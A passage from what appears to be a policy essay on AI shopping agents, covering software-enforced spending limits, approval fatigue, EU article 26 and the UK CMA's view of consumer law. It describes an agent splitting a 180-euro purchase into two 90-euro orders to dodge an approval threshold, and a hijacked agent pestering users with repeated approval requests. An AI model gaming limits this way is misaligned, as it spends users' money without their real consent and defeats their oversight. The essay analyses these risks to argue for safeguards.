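1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 78 per cent

A plain-language instruction to an agent isn't enough to protect a budget. Software that the agent can't change should enforce the limit, preferably at the bank or in the payment token. The Digital Fairness Act would do more good if it required providers to enforce users' settings this way, because a model that has only been told to ask first may occasionally spend without asking.

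An agent can also obey the letter of a limit while defeating its purpose. If it has to ask about purchases over 100 euros and its user is slow to answer, the quickest way to buy 180 euros' worth of kitchen equipment is to place two orders for 90. Employees have long split invoices in the same way to avoid needing a manager's approval. An agent needn't intend to deceive anyone to do this; it may simply be looking for a way to reach its goal within the rule. Adding together all orders from the same shop within a day would catch the simplest version.

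### Approval fatigue

When software can't fully guarantee good purchases, asking the user more often is of limited help, because people soon stop reading the questions. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the permission requests it showed them. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable, but someone who has approved the last 20 requests is unlikely to study the next one.

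Another Anthropic study from the same year suggests that, as people gain experience with an agent, they stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. New users of Claude Code let it work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent. This works for a programmer with the agent's output on the screen, but a shopper who has put the phone away can only step in if the purchase can still be stopped when they next look.

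Fatigue depends on how questions are designed as well as how many there are. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked past 70 per cent of warnings about insecure connections, whereas Firefox users clicked past only a third. For warnings about malicious software and fake websites, the figures were about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. The two browsers had different users and showed their warnings in different situations, so design can't explain the whole gap, but people clearly do pay attention to some warnings.

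An agent should therefore ask rarely and say what is unusual about the purchase. A user learns almost nothing from "Approve 180 euros?" but has a reason to stop after reading "This is a subscription, and you have never bought from this shop." Article 26 requires the price and the seller's identity, which is a sensible minimum. But a user who sees the same list every time will learn to skip it, so providers should put the unusual fact first.

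Attackers can exploit fatigue. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems after sending a contractor one login request after another until the contractor accepted. A dishonest seller could similarly have a hijacked agent ask its user about the same gift card over and over. The solution is to limit repeated questions, so that a refusal stands for at least a day.

None of this helps the wholesale agent much, because it orders too fast for anyone to approve each purchase. Article 26 also doesn't apply to it, since the distributor isn't a consumer. Businesses will have to rely on limits that software enforces, and their managers should approve changes to those limits instead of individual orders.

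### The British view that existing law is enough

The UK has so far chosen not to write special rules. Its consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published a research paper on agentic AI and a guide for businesses in March 2026, as Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* explains. The CMA believes that existing consumer law can deal with the risks, according to TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it fine companies up to 10 per cent of their global turnover for breaking consumer law.

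The guide tells businesses not to mislead people about whether they are dealing with an AI agent or about what it can do. Businesses should also build consumer law into the design of their agents, monitor the results and fix problems quickly. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers CMA guidance* notes that the guide isn't legally binding but shows how the CMA intends to enforce the law. A company can't excuse itself by saying its agent acted autonomously or the technology was complicated.

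*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports that last point. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a passenger. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which summarises a report by several UK regulators, mentions the case. Existing law deals fairly easily with a chatbot that misinforms the company's own customer. The regulators were less sure about agents that carry out several steps at once when the consumer used to decide on each step separately. They questioned whether consent to all the steps together still means much.

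The British approach has the advantage of applying now, while the EU's rules may not apply until 2030. Its general duties also won't become obsolete when a new protocol replaces the current one. If a provider secretly took a commission on the coffee machine, the CMA could probably treat the failure to disclose it as a misleading omission, and it wouldn't need a definition of an automated system to do so.

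A provider can't easily work out from general duties how to obtain consent beforehand. A British user might get three clear settings, or one switch that allows everything, and either could be lawful if the provider described it honestly. Each company would have to guess how often its agent should ask, and whether a limit in the agent's instructions is enough or has to be built into the payment system. In the EU, the text of article 26 would settle how often an agent should ask, while companies in the UK may have to wait until the CMA brings a case.
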